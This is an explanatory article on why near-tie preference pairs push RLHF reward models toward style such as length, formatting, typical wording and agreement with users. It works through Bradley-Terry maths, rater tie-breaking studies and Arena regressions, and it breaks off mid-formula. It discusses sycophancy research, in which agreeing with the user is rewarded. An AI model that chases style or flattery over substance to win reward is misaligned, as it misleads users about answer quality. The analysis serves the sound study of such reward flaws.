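# How near-ties between answers teach reward models to prefer style

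## What is a near-tie, and how does a reward model learn from one?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Developers train it on people's choices between answers, then use its scores to train a chatbot, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the one that a rater chose. A near-tie is a pair whose answers differ so little in substance that raters cannot reliably tell which is better. It usually enters the training data with a winner and a loser, like any other pair.

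### One pair and its label

*TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) includes a real example from UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset rated by the language model GPT-4. The question in the prompt is what activity Ninette de Valois was professionally involved in. Both answers name ballet and list her roles as dancer, choreographer and founder of the Royal Ballet. The first adds a line giving its confidence as 95%, while the second uses two sentences and lists the roles in a slightly different order. GPT-4 gave both a score of 8.5. In the version of the dataset that developers commonly use for training, the first answer is nevertheless the preferred one and the second the dispreferred one.

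Substance is what makes an answer good for the task: correctness, relevance and completeness. These two answers match on substance. A style feature is a property of an answer's presentation, such as length, lists, bold text, tone or familiar wording. Here the answers differ in two style features, the confidence line and the sentence order. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but does not make an answer better. Style features are not always spurious. Numbered steps help someone follow a recipe, so a reward model that scores them highly there is correct. But if answers with a confidence line won most of their comparisons without being any more accurate or better calibrated, the line would be a spurious feature.

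Human raters produce labels in much the same way. For *Llama 2* (2023), an early chat model that Meta documented unusually fully, annotators wrote a prompt, read two answers from two variants of the model, and picked one. They could not declare a tie, only grade their choice on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons and reduced each one to a chosen and a rejected answer.

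That reduction discards the reason for the choice. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, studied generative reward models, which write a critique of both answers before picking the better one. They compared these critiques with those of human raters and found that 20 to 30% of the correct picks rested on a flawed critique, even in strong models. With only two possible outcomes, a model can easily be right for a bad reason, and training on only the label "A" or "B" can't distinguish good reasons from bad ones.

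### From label to score

To turn labels into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, then

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where σ is the logistic function. Only the gap between the scores counts. Equal scores mean a 50% chance for each answer, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that raters choose the higher-scoring one, and a gap of 2 means 88%.

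Training runs the formula backwards, from choices to scores. For each pair the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

which is small when the reward model already gives the chosen answer a much higher score. At a gap of 1 in the right direction the loss is 0.31, at a gap of zero 0.69, and at a gap of 1 in the wrong direction 1.31. Each training step changes the network's weights so as to lower the loss, and the strength of the pull on the gap is one minus the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. For the same three cases that comes to 0.27, 0.5 and 0.73. The pull weakens as the gap grows, but it never reaches zero and never changes direction.

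The right gap between the scores of the two ballet answers is zero, so a reward model that scores them equally has made no mistake. But the loss still pulls with a strength of 0.5 towards the answer with the confidence line. It would pull just as hard on a pair with one true and one false answer that the model had so far scored equally. Guo and colleagues point out that the version of this loss in DPO, a training method described below, also keeps pushing in one direction on tied answers. Meta softened the effect a little by adding a margin to the loss, large for clearly different answers and small for similar ones. The margin changed the target gap, but the loss still favoured the answer labelled as the winner.

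The two answers in the ballet pair state the same facts, so the network can widen the gap between their scores only by giving weight to some other difference between the texts.

### From score to policy

The policy is the language model that developers train or select to score highly under the reward model. The simplest method, best-of-N, is to sample N answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest reward. Meta did this for *Llama 2* and then trained the policy on the answers it kept.

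KL-regularised optimisation changes the policy's weights to raise its average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour:

maximise: average reward − (1/η) × KL(policy, starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities for different answers have moved from those of the starting model. The symbol η stands for optimisation pressure, and a larger η pushes the policy harder towards high reward.

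Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the preference pairs. In place of a reward model's score, it uses the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model, multiplied by 1/η. The loss keeps its Bradley-Terry form, so the label on a near-tie changes the policy directly.

### Random and systematic error

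Raters make mistakes on every kind of pair, but a reward model can tolerate many of them if they are random. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) state the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions about these errors in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Each answer has a fixed true value, which each rater perceives with a personal error. The difference between the errors on the two answers follows a logistic distribution, independently from pair to pair. Under these assumptions, raters are equally likely to prefer either answer in an exact tie.

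If many raters judged the ballet pair, their coin-toss choices would cancel out and the gap would settle near zero. But Sun and colleagues note that each answer is typically compared with only one other answer, and only once. A reward model therefore has to combine what it learns from different pairs through the features their answers share. Errors cancel only if they favor a feature in some pairs and count against it in others.

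Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 near-ties in which one answer has bullet points and the other does not. If raters choose by tossing a fair coin, they will pick the bulleted answer about 500 times, give or take 16, and a reward model will learn almost nothing about bullets from the whole set. Now suppose raters who see no difference in substance choose the bulleted answer 55% of the time. This is systematic tie-breaking, in which raters settle near-ties in the same direction on a style feature more often than chance. The expected count is now 550, and on these pairs the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the model gives bullets a score bonus of log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Training on 100,000 such pairs would make the estimate of this bonus more precise but would not remove it.

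A lean of this size is hard to see in a small sample. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for the number of judgments needed to detect a departure from 50% with 90% reliability, which is 2.63 divided by the square of the departure. A 55% preference departs by 0.05, so detecting it takes about 1,050 judgments. Someone reading a few dozen pairs would miss the lean, but a training set of a million comparisons contains ample evidence of it. The Bradley-Terry assumptions also don't allow for an error that raters share, so the loss counts such an error as part of the answer's value.

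Some measurements suggest how close raters come to chance (50%) on weak preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days. They chose the same side 73.9% of the time where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better", though the sample was only 75 comparisons. Meta's far larger test sets for *Llama 2* show a similar drop in how often the reward model agrees with annotators. The helpfulness model agreed with the annotator on 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs in the helpfulness test set and 54.7% of the "negligibly better / unsure" ones.

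### How often raters declare a tie

Raters often declare a tie when they are allowed to. The largest public record comes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena), a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for one answer, for a tie, or for "both are bad". Guo and colleagues counted 29.4% ties in a set of 33,000 Arena conversations released by LMSYS (2023), the research organisation then behind the site. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) reports that the set has separate labels for "tie" and "tie (bothbad)", and Guo and colleagues do not specify whether their figure includes both. In UltraFeedback, they found identical scores for 17.0% of 383,000 pairs.

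Newer papers count the two labels separately. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analysed a smaller English-language set that runs into 2025 in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*. *RSI Arena* (2026) adds 1,291 valid votes from a four-day arena held online and at a language-model conference.

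| Source | Votes from | Tie | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | May 2023 to August 2024 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Fradkin and colleagues | June to August 2024, April to July 2025 | 17% | 15% |
| *RSI Arena* | 2026 | 12.3% | 10.0% |

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 30 to 40% draws in three Arena datasets, about the sum of the two columns in the larger counts. A "both bad" vote is weaker evidence of a near-tie, since one bad answer may still be worse than the other.

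Tie votes are only a rough measure of near-ties, because raters disagree about when to declare a tie. Five annotators judged 120 pairs for *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), and in 63% of the cases where two of them differed, one had declared a tie and the other had picked a winner. The wording of the question matters even more. Raters for *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark in seven languages, declared a tie on truthfulness in 72.4% of pairs and on safety in 94.6%, but on overall quality in only 13.8%. Differences in relevance and naturalness, where ties were less common, may explain many of the overall verdicts. Still, people who see no difference in truthfulness between two answers will mostly pick a winner when asked a general question, even if they can declare a tie, so tie votes probably undercount near-ties.

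### Why better models should produce more of them

Suppose two answers are each correct with probability q, independently of each other. They differ in correctness only when exactly one is correct, which happens with probability 2q(1 − q). This is 50% when q is 0.5, 18% when q is 0.9 and 2% when q is 0.99. As a model improves on a fixed set of questions, a growing share of its preference pairs consists of two correct answers. These answers can still differ in substance, such as in completeness, but the differences are smaller and harder to judge.

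Meta saw something like this over successive rounds of collection for *Llama 2*. As better versions of the model supplied the answers, annotators marked a larger share of pairs "negligibly better / unsure". Tang and colleagues' finding that draws are 1.37 times as likely on very easy questions also fits, since more questions are easy for a stronger model.

The Arena figures show no such rise. If anything, the tie share in the table drifts down. These figures are a poor test, because visitors, questions and models all changed together. Chen and colleagues held the models fixed and found that the tie share stayed flat while "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, so voters' standards had changed too. It is also unsettled whether evenly matched models tie more often. Lee finds that ties concentrate among pairs of models whose decisive votes split almost evenly. Tang and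 colleagues measure closeness by the gap in overall rating and find almost no relation. Among votes that name a winner, closely related models can split opinion less evenly than expected. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that votes between two versions of one model were as one-sided as the Bradley-Terry model predicts for a score gap 37% larger than the actual one.

Arena mostly compares models from different companies, while Meta drew both answers in a training pair from variants of its own latest model. The expectation of more near-ties applies most directly to pairs like Meta's, and the direct evidence for those comes from a single model family from 2023.

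## When two answers are equally good, what decides the rater's choice?

Half a century ago, psychologists found that most people chose quite predictably between options they had themselves judged equal. The Bradley-Terry model instead treats a choice between two equally good answers as a coin toss.

### Choosing between options of equal value

In *Consistency of Choice Between Equally-Valued Alternatives*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (1974) had people make two options equal and later choose between them. In one experiment, 41 students read about two baseball players, each described by a batting average and a number of home runs. One of the four numbers was missing, and each student filled in the value that would make the players equally good. Three weeks later, and again a week after that, the students ranked the same two players among others. If they had chosen at random, about 10 of the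 41 would have put the player with the better batting average ahead both times, but 22 did. Another 6 put the home-run hitter ahead both times.

In a second experiment, 101 students chose between pairs of options of ten kinds, including gift packages, car tires and routes to work. They chose the option that was better on the dimension they considered more important 78% of the time, and 80% gave the same answer a week later. Psychologists now call this tendency to favor the more important dimension the prominence effect.

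The students might have matched the options badly, so Slovic told 11 office staff about two typists, one faster and one neater, and asked them to assume that the two advantages exactly offset each other. Ten picked the neater typist. One of them explained that other people would see the quality of the page but would not know how fast someone had typed it. When six more employees faced the same choice in an interview, five picked the neater typist and the sixth suggested flipping a coin. Slovic's explanation is that people settle hard choices on grounds that they can easily justify to themselves and to others.

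These experiments show that people break ties consistently, but not that they break them on style. Slovic's options differed a good deal on two things that people cared about. If one answer were more accurate and the other better presented, and a rater valued them equally overall, the prominence effect would probably lead the rater to choose the more accurate one. In most near-ties, the answers hardly differ in accuracy, so the rater has to choose on some other basis.

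### Falling back on the next attribute

Amos Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, described a rule for this situation. Let s(A) be the substance of answer A as the rater perceives it, f(A) the amount of some style feature, and ε a threshold below which differences in substance don't count. Then:

- if s(A) − s(B) > ε, choose A;
- if s(B) − s(A) > ε, choose B;
- otherwise, choose the answer with more of f.

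This rule is called a lexicographic semiorder. It is lexicographic because the rater checks attributes in a fixed order, like letters in a dictionary, and a semiorder because the rater treats small differences as ties. Tversky's example is an employer who wants the brightest applicant but knows that IQ scores are unreliable. If two applicants' scores differ by less than 3 points, the employer hires the more experienced one. Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, extended the rule to longer sequences of criteria, where the first criterion with a large enough gap determines the choice.

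A rater comparing the two ballet answers would find no difference in substance, so they would judge by the next thing they noticed, such as the confidence line. If the choice were between a true answer and a false one, a rater who knew the subject would decide on substance alone.

The rater does not need to fall back on style very often. Suppose two answers are equally good and the perceived gap lies within the threshold in a share w of such pairs. In the other pairs the rater imagines a difference, which is equally likely to favor either answer. If the rater always settles the first group in favor of bullet points, then

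P(bulleted answer chosen) = (1 − w)/2 + w = 1/2 + w/2

A 55% preference for bullets, as in the earlier example of 1,000 near-ties, requires only w = 0.1.

Tversky tested the rule on students choosing between college applicants. The students knew that intellectual ability should matter most, but that emotional stability and social skill also counted. Of 36 students, 15 followed the rule in a trial session and came back for the main test, which used profiles spaced to suit each student's threshold. When two applicants differed only slightly in ability, they picked the less able but more stable and sociable one in 140 of 180 choices. When the difference was largest, they did so in 2 of 45. The rule therefore describes some people well, though most of the original 36 did not follow it closely enough to qualify for the main test.

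Tversky mainly claimed that the rule leads people into circular preferences, where they choose x over y, y over z, and z over x. No single score per answer can represent such a circle. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) re-examined Tversky's data along with more than 20 other studies and concluded that unambiguous evidence for such circles was lacking. Systematic tie-breaking doesn't depend on them, since it could also come from an additive rule, in which style adds a little to the value of every answer. A bonus of 0.2 on the Bradley-Terry scale raises an answer's chance of being chosen from 50% to 55% in a tie, but only from 95% to 96% when the answer is already far ahead. Under either rule, style affects choices most visibly when answers are nearly tied.

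When one answer is noticeably better, style has no influence under Tversky's rule, but under the additive rule enough style can outweigh the difference in substance. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favorably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors, which is consistent with the additive rule. Unless the evaluators missed the factual errors, style can decide the choice even when the answers aren't nearly tied.

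### Familiar wording

One of the most direct measurements on answers from language models concerns typicality, meaning how predictable a text is. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, measured it with base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no training on human preferences. An answer is typical if a base model gives its words a high average probability. They then assumed that

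reward = true quality + α × log-probability of the answer under the base model + noise

where α is the weight that raters give to typicality. If raters don't care about it, α is zero.

To hold correctness fixed, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which human annotators rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and tested whether the more typical answer received the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer that was more typical by one standard deviation had about a 59% chance of receiving the higher helpfulness rating. Across all 28,283 pairs, after correcting for differences in correctness, α was 0.46 and 0.49 for the two models, about ten standard errors from zero.

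However, correctness is only part of substance. The more typical answer may also have been clearer or more complete, and annotators should reward that. They scored the answers one at a time, so they never had to break a tie. The regression also omits length, which may matter because later words in a long text are often easier to predict.

Zhang and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets with five base models, using 2,500 pairs from each dataset. The preferred answer was the more typical one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the dataset and base model. This evidence is broader but weaker, since the comparisons did not hold correctness fixed and GPT-4 had labelled one of the datasets. A preference for typical answers matters when training a policy because it favors the answers the starting model is already most likely to produce.

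### Length and formatting in public votes

Chatbot Arena's votes made it possible to estimate the effect of length and formatting on a large scale. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the site's operators added style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(β(A) − β(B) + γ · z)

Here β is the overall strength of the model that wrote each answer, z lists the style differences between the answers, and γ gives the weight of each difference. The length entry in z is the difference in tokens (words or pieces of words) divided by the two answers' total, so 20 extra tokens count for more between short answers than between long ones. A final scaling step makes the weights comparable.

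In April 2025 Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, repeated the regression with emoji and tone added.

| Style feature | 2024, length and formatting | 2024, formatting only | 2025, with emoji and tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.014 |

Between equally strong models, an answer that is one standard deviation longer wins about 56% of votes, assuming the units are standard deviations, as is usual. The same increase in lists yields only 51%. Lists look more important when length is left out of the analysis, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for longer answers. Correcting for these effects moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th place in the 2024 ranking and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Other public rankings have since adopted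 such corrections. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, from September 2025, describes corrections for length, formatting and loading time.

Tone is harder to interpret. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of the 2025 comparisons, but that raw figure also reflects the answers' length and which models wrote them. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, in 54% of cases. Chen and colleagues suggest that users had asked to be insulted for fun, in which case the tone was part of the task.

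The regressions control for the average strength of the two models, but they cannot control for the quality of the two specific answers being compared. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. The length weight therefore probably overstates how much raters prefer length itself, because it also includes their preference for what the extra words contain.

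### Agreement with the user, and features nobody chose in advance

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, ran a regression on 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, an early public dataset of human choices from the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. The regression predicted 71.3% of unseen choices correctly from these comparisons alone. A preference model (another name for a reward model) with 52 billion parameters predicted about 72% correctly on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chances of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, and truthfulness also helped.

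In a second experiment in the same work, crowd-workers who had no internet access to check the facts chose between an answer that corrected a misconception and a persuasive one that endorsed it. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The answers in these pairs differ greatly in substance, so they are not near-ties. But Tversky's rule depends on the difference the rater perceives, and a rater who can't see the difference may fall back on style, just as in a real tie.

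Newer evidence suggests that raters' preference for agreement is smaller and less consistent than earlier work implied. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines hh-rlhf, Chatbot Arena and a newer dataset, Community Alignment, using a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the effect varied between datasets. The largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate, so at least part of the 2023 result may come from raters rewarding answers that agreed with users who were right.

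These regressions can detect only the features that researchers thought to include. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that redescribe each text as a few active features from a large learned set. Across seven datasets, a small number of features that people can interpret accounted for most of what was predictable about the choices. The method also separates the preferences that a dataset can measure from those that its raters express. For example, if both answers in every pair had the same length, no one could tell from the labels whether raters preferred longer answers, however strong that preference was.

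### How often two raters agree

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) cites work in which two raters agreed on 73 to 77% of comparisons between summaries and 63% of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. If every pair were equally hard, 63% agreement would mean that each rater picks the majority's answer about 75% of the time, since 0.75² + 0.25² is roughly 0.63. Real datasets mix easy pairs with near-ties, where agreement is much closer to 50%.

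Broukhim and colleagues also collected new ratings, on a 100-point scale, for pairs of answers to 100 prompts. For written answers, only about 24% of the variation in one person's ratings reflected differences between answers that other raters also saw. Averaging the ratings of about nine people raised that share to 74%. Other participants heard the same answers read aloud. The average ratings from about nine readers and about nine listeners favored the same answer for 53 of the 100 prompts, which is close to chance. Readers and listeners agreed more often on pairs with a larger gap in ratings, as one would expect if presentation matters most when the answers are close in substance.

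In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had three to five annotators judge most pairs of answers. Annotators could not rate two valid answers as equally good, a rule meant to keep them from avoiding a choice. Their agreement on the direction and strength of preference was moderate, at 0.489 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In 22% of pairs the verdicts averaged roughly zero, and the researchers left these pairs out of training. Yet when two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. The researchers take this as a sign that direct comparison reveals finer differences in quality, but a shared habit of breaking ties the same way would produce the same pattern.

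The order of the answers can help tell these apart, because being shown second does not make an answer better. Annotators slightly preferred the second answer in 18.5% of pairs and the first in 14.8%, so the second won 56% of the slight preferences, compared with only 52% of the stronger ones. The researchers note that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. But that should have made the lean at least as large among strong preferences, so a habit of favoring the most recent answer seems more likely. Broukhim and colleagues found a similar habit, with an effect of 2.6 points out of 100, in an experiment that balanced the order.

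Raters can share a preference for a style even when they agree little more often than chance. If every rater picks the bulleted answer in 55% of near-ties, independently of the others, two raters agree on 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5% of them. Someone looking only at agreement would conclude that the raters were guessing, even though the pooled labels favor the bulleted answer 55% of the time.

### Which tastes cancel out?

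People do not all break ties the same way. In another of Slovic's experiments, nine smokers chose between bundles of cigarettes and money that they had rated as equally attractive. Five reliably took the bundle with more money, one reliably took the one with more cigarettes, and two showed no clear pattern. If half of all raters always chose bulleted answers in a near-tie and the other half always avoided them, the pooled labels would split evenly, even though every rater was consistent. A reward model trained on everyone's choices learns the average preference, so it learns to prefer a style only if more than half of the raters share that preference or if the preference is stronger on one side.

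Telling differences in taste from carelessness requires many judgments of the same prompt, which most datasets lack. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset partly for this purpose, and it includes 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each. Careless or unstable judgments do not necessarily cancel out. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that inconsistency in two datasets leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. People may have no settled opinion about harm, so the figure is weak evidence of how large the lean is on ordinary near-ties.

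The preference for longer answers holds up best when averaged across raters. Arena's visitors showed it in both 2024 and 2025, as did the paid US participants in Broukhim and colleagues' experiment. In that experiment, the preference was weaker when people listened to the answers than when they read the same words. The difference was only just statistically significant, but it suggests that raters favor long answers partly because of how they look on the page. The preference for typical wording also holds up. In all 20 combinations of dataset and base model that Zhang and colleagues tested, a majority favored the more typical answer.

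Formatting has a much smaller average effect once length is accounted for, and the weight on emoji in the 2025 Arena regression is −0.004, which is practically zero. Voters may not care about emoji, or those who like them may cancel out those who dislike them. A reward model trained on the pooled votes would give the same score in both cases.

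## Why does noise on substance leave style as the clearest signal?

When raters share a preference for longer answers, their labels reflect both that preference and whatever they noticed about substance, which in a near-tie is very little. Two worked examples with invented numbers show what a reward model learns from such labels. Both use an additive reward, which is a score for substance plus a score for style. Statisticians have built Bradley-Terry scores from features in this way since at least 1973, according to the history in Sun and colleagues.

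### A dataset of near-ties

Suppose that in every pair one answer is slightly better and one has more bullet points. In half of the pairs the same answer has both advantages, and in the other half each answer has one. Raters choose the slightly better answer 52% of the time and the answer with more bullet points 65% of the time. An additive reward model predicts

log-odds of choosing A over B = a·x + b·z

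where x is +1 if A is the slightly better answer and −1 if B is, and z is +1 if A has more bullet points and −1 if B does. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), which in the Bradley-Terry model equals the gap between the two scores. Training has to find the weights a and b.

The two percentages determine both weights. They imply that an answer with both advantages wins 67% of the time, and that a worse answer with more bullet points beats a better plain one 63% of the time. Then

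a + b = log(0.67/0.33) = 0.71

b − a = log(0.63/0.37) = 0.53

which gives a ≈ 0.09 for substance and b ≈ 0.62 for style. A better but plain answer wins only 37% of the time. A reward model with these weights describes the raters perfectly, and it gives the worse answer the higher score whenever that answer has more bullet points.

Detecting the 52% preference takes about 56 times as many pairs as detecting the 65% preference. The standard error of a percentage from n pairs is about 0.5/√n, and a common minimum for detection is a percentage two standard errors away from 50%. The 52% preference therefore takes about 1/0.02² = 2,500 pairs to detect, and the 65% preference about 1/0.15², or 45. Lee's stricter rule from earlier raises these numbers to about 6,600 and 120 but leaves the ratio the same. The table gives the expected weights and their standard errors.

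| Near-ties in the data | Style weight | Substance weight |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.62 ± 0.31 | 0.09 ± 0.31 |
| 2,500 | 0.62 ± 0.04 | 0.09 ± 0.04 |
| 100,000 | 0.62 ± 0.007 | 0.09 ± 0.007 |

With 45 pairs, the estimated substance weight has the wrong sign about 39% of the time, so the reward model might well penalise better answers. With 100,000 pairs, the sign is almost certainly right, but the style weight is still seven times the substance weight. At any given sample size, both weights have the same standard error, so style is easier to detect only because its effect is larger.

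A 65% preference for style is high but plausible. In the second stage of voting in *RSI Arena*, a difference of one standard deviation had a weight of 0.39 for length and 0.22 for list items. An answer ahead by that much on both would have a bonus of about 0.62, the same as in the example. These estimates are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 0.56 for length, and in the first stage the length weight was not clearly different from zero. The LMSYS weights from 2024 add up to only 0.28 for the same two features, enough to win 57% of otherwise even votes.

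### What noise does to the weights

Random noise does not raise the style weight. If coin tosses replaced a fifth of the labels in the example, the style weight would fall from 0.62 to 0.49 and the substance weight from 0.09 to 0.07, so the ratio between them would hardly change. Detecting the effect of either style or substance would take 56% more pairs.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested how random labels affect trained reward models. On RewardBench, a public test of whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, average accuracy was 80% when a quarter of the training labels were random, 72% when three quarters were, and 53% when all were, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With three quarters of the labels random, accuracy was still 87% on ordinary chat questions but only 55% on a harder set. Random labels therefore seem to destroy weaker signals first, as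 one would expect if weaker signals take more pairs to learn.

The noise in real preference data also varies from one comparison to another. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes it as instance-dependent, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. Near-ties are an extreme case because the difference in substance is small compared with the raters' errors.

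As the difference in substance shrinks, the same preference for style decides more comparisons. With a style weight of 0.62, a better but plain answer that would win 90% of the time on substance alone wins 83% of the time. In the near-ties example, the better but plain answer wins 37% of the time.

Small gaps also slow learning in simulations. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) trained small networks on comparisons among 16 items with known scores. They then widened the smallest gaps by spacing the scores evenly in the same order. Networks trained with this spacing ranked the items much more accurately, especially when data were scarce. The benefit was largest for the pairs that had been closest together, and it shrank as the number of comparisons grew.

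More comparisons do not remove a lean that raters share, as the earlier example of 1,000 near-ties showed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make the same argument in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* about a hypothetical lean that stressful working conditions could cause, though they offer no data on how often this happens. They add that if the same conditions affect many raters at once, the raters' judgments are not independent, so averaging them improves precision less.

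### Ties mixed with clear cases

The first example assumed that style adds the same amount to every comparison. The second example uses Tversky's rule, under which style matters only when raters see no difference in substance.

Suppose 70% of the pairs are exact ties, in which raters choose the more styled answer 65% of the time. The other 30% have a clear difference in substance, and raters choose the better answer 90% of the time whichever answer has more style. As before, style and substance are unrelated across pairs. Let x be 0 in a tie and ±1 in a clear pair. The Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest when

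- substance weight a ≈ 2.31
- style weight b ≈ 0.535

The best style weight for the ties alone would be log(0.65/0.35), or 0.62. Adding the clear pairs, where style doesn't influence the raters, lowers it only to 0.535.

This compromise never exactly matches the raters' choices. In ties, the reward model gives the answer with more style a 63% chance of winning, while raters choose it 65% of the time. In clear pairs, raters choose the better answer 90% of the time regardless of style, but the model gives it a 94.5% chance when it has more style and an 85.5% chance when it has less. These errors are small. Larger ones arise when the difference in substance is between a tie and a clear case.

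If the score rises in proportion to substance, style outweighs any difference in substance smaller than 23% of a clear one (0.535/2.31). When the difference is a tenth of a clear one, the model gives the better but plain answer a 42% chance of being preferred. Raters may be able to see some of these small differences, and whenever they can, they choose the better answer under Tversky's rule. A reward model can therefore prefer the worse answer for its style where the raters never would have.

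The style weight depends on how many of the pairs are ties, with everything else in the example unchanged:

| Exact ties in the data | Style weight | Largest substance gap that style outweighs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 6% of a clear gap |
| 30% | 0.33 | 15% |
| 70% | 0.535 | 23% |
| 90% | 0.60 | 25% |

Here, more near-ties raise the style weight because the raters use style to decide them. If the raters tossed a coin instead, the style weight would be zero in every row.

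### One score for every comparison

A more flexible network that still gives each answer a single score could not solve the problem in the second example. Suppose bullet points win ties both among mediocre answers and among good ones. The score must then include a bonus for bullet points at both levels of quality, though its size may differ between them. This bonus widens the score gap between a good answer and a mediocre one when only the good answer has bullet points, and narrows it when only the mediocre answer does. The model therefore has to predict different win rates for the good answer in these two comparisons, even if raters prefer it equally often in both.

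Other choice models avoid this restriction. In *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (2020), the value of an item depends on what it is compared with. Such a model could count style only when two answers match on substance. But best-of-N and reinforcement learning normally need to score each answer on its own.

Pukdee and colleagues proved that when no set of scores can reproduce the raters' choices, the Bradley-Terry loss selects the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones, as measured by KL divergence averaged over the pairs in the data. In their simulations, when the labels followed a Bradley-Terry model, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points as the data grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons. When the labels did not follow one, the error fell from 10.2 to 6.6 points, even though the scores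 were converging on the best available ones.

Voting theory offers another description of the compromise. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that Bradley-Terry training ranks options by their Borda count when the training data omits some of what influenced the raters. An option's Borda count is in effect its average chance of winning against the alternatives. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces the identity behind this result to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

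Averaging in this way can reverse a preference that raters clearly hold. For example, raters might choose a plain answer A over a bulleted answer B 90% of the time because A is noticeably better. Ten other answers to the same prompt lie between them in quality, too close to either for raters to see a difference. Five of the ten have bullet points, and raters choose the bulleted answer in 65% of the ties where only one answer has them. B then wins 57.5% of its comparisons with the ten, and A wins 42.5%. If every pair of answers is compared equally often, including A and B, A's average chance of winning is 47% and B's is 53%, so the reward model gives B the higher score.

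This result assumes unlimited data and a network that can assign any score to any answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes that real reward models are trained on only a sparse sample of comparisons and have to generalise from one prompt to another. The reversal also depends on how many answers lie close to both A and B and how often they appear in the comparisons.

### A general formula for the style weight

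In both worked examples, style was unrelated to substance. In real data, better answers may also be longer or better organised. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula that allows for such correlations. Each answer's score is a weighted sum of two sets of features, which the paper calls causal (substance) and spurious (style). The analysis concerns DPO, but an appendix shows that training a linear reward model is a special case.

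With one feature of each kind, the formula needs five averages over the training pairs:

- m₁ and m₂ are the average differences in substance and in style, chosen answer minus rejected answer.
- v₁ and v₂ are the averages of the squared differences in substance and in style.
- k is the average of the substance difference times the style difference. It is positive if better answers tend to have more style.

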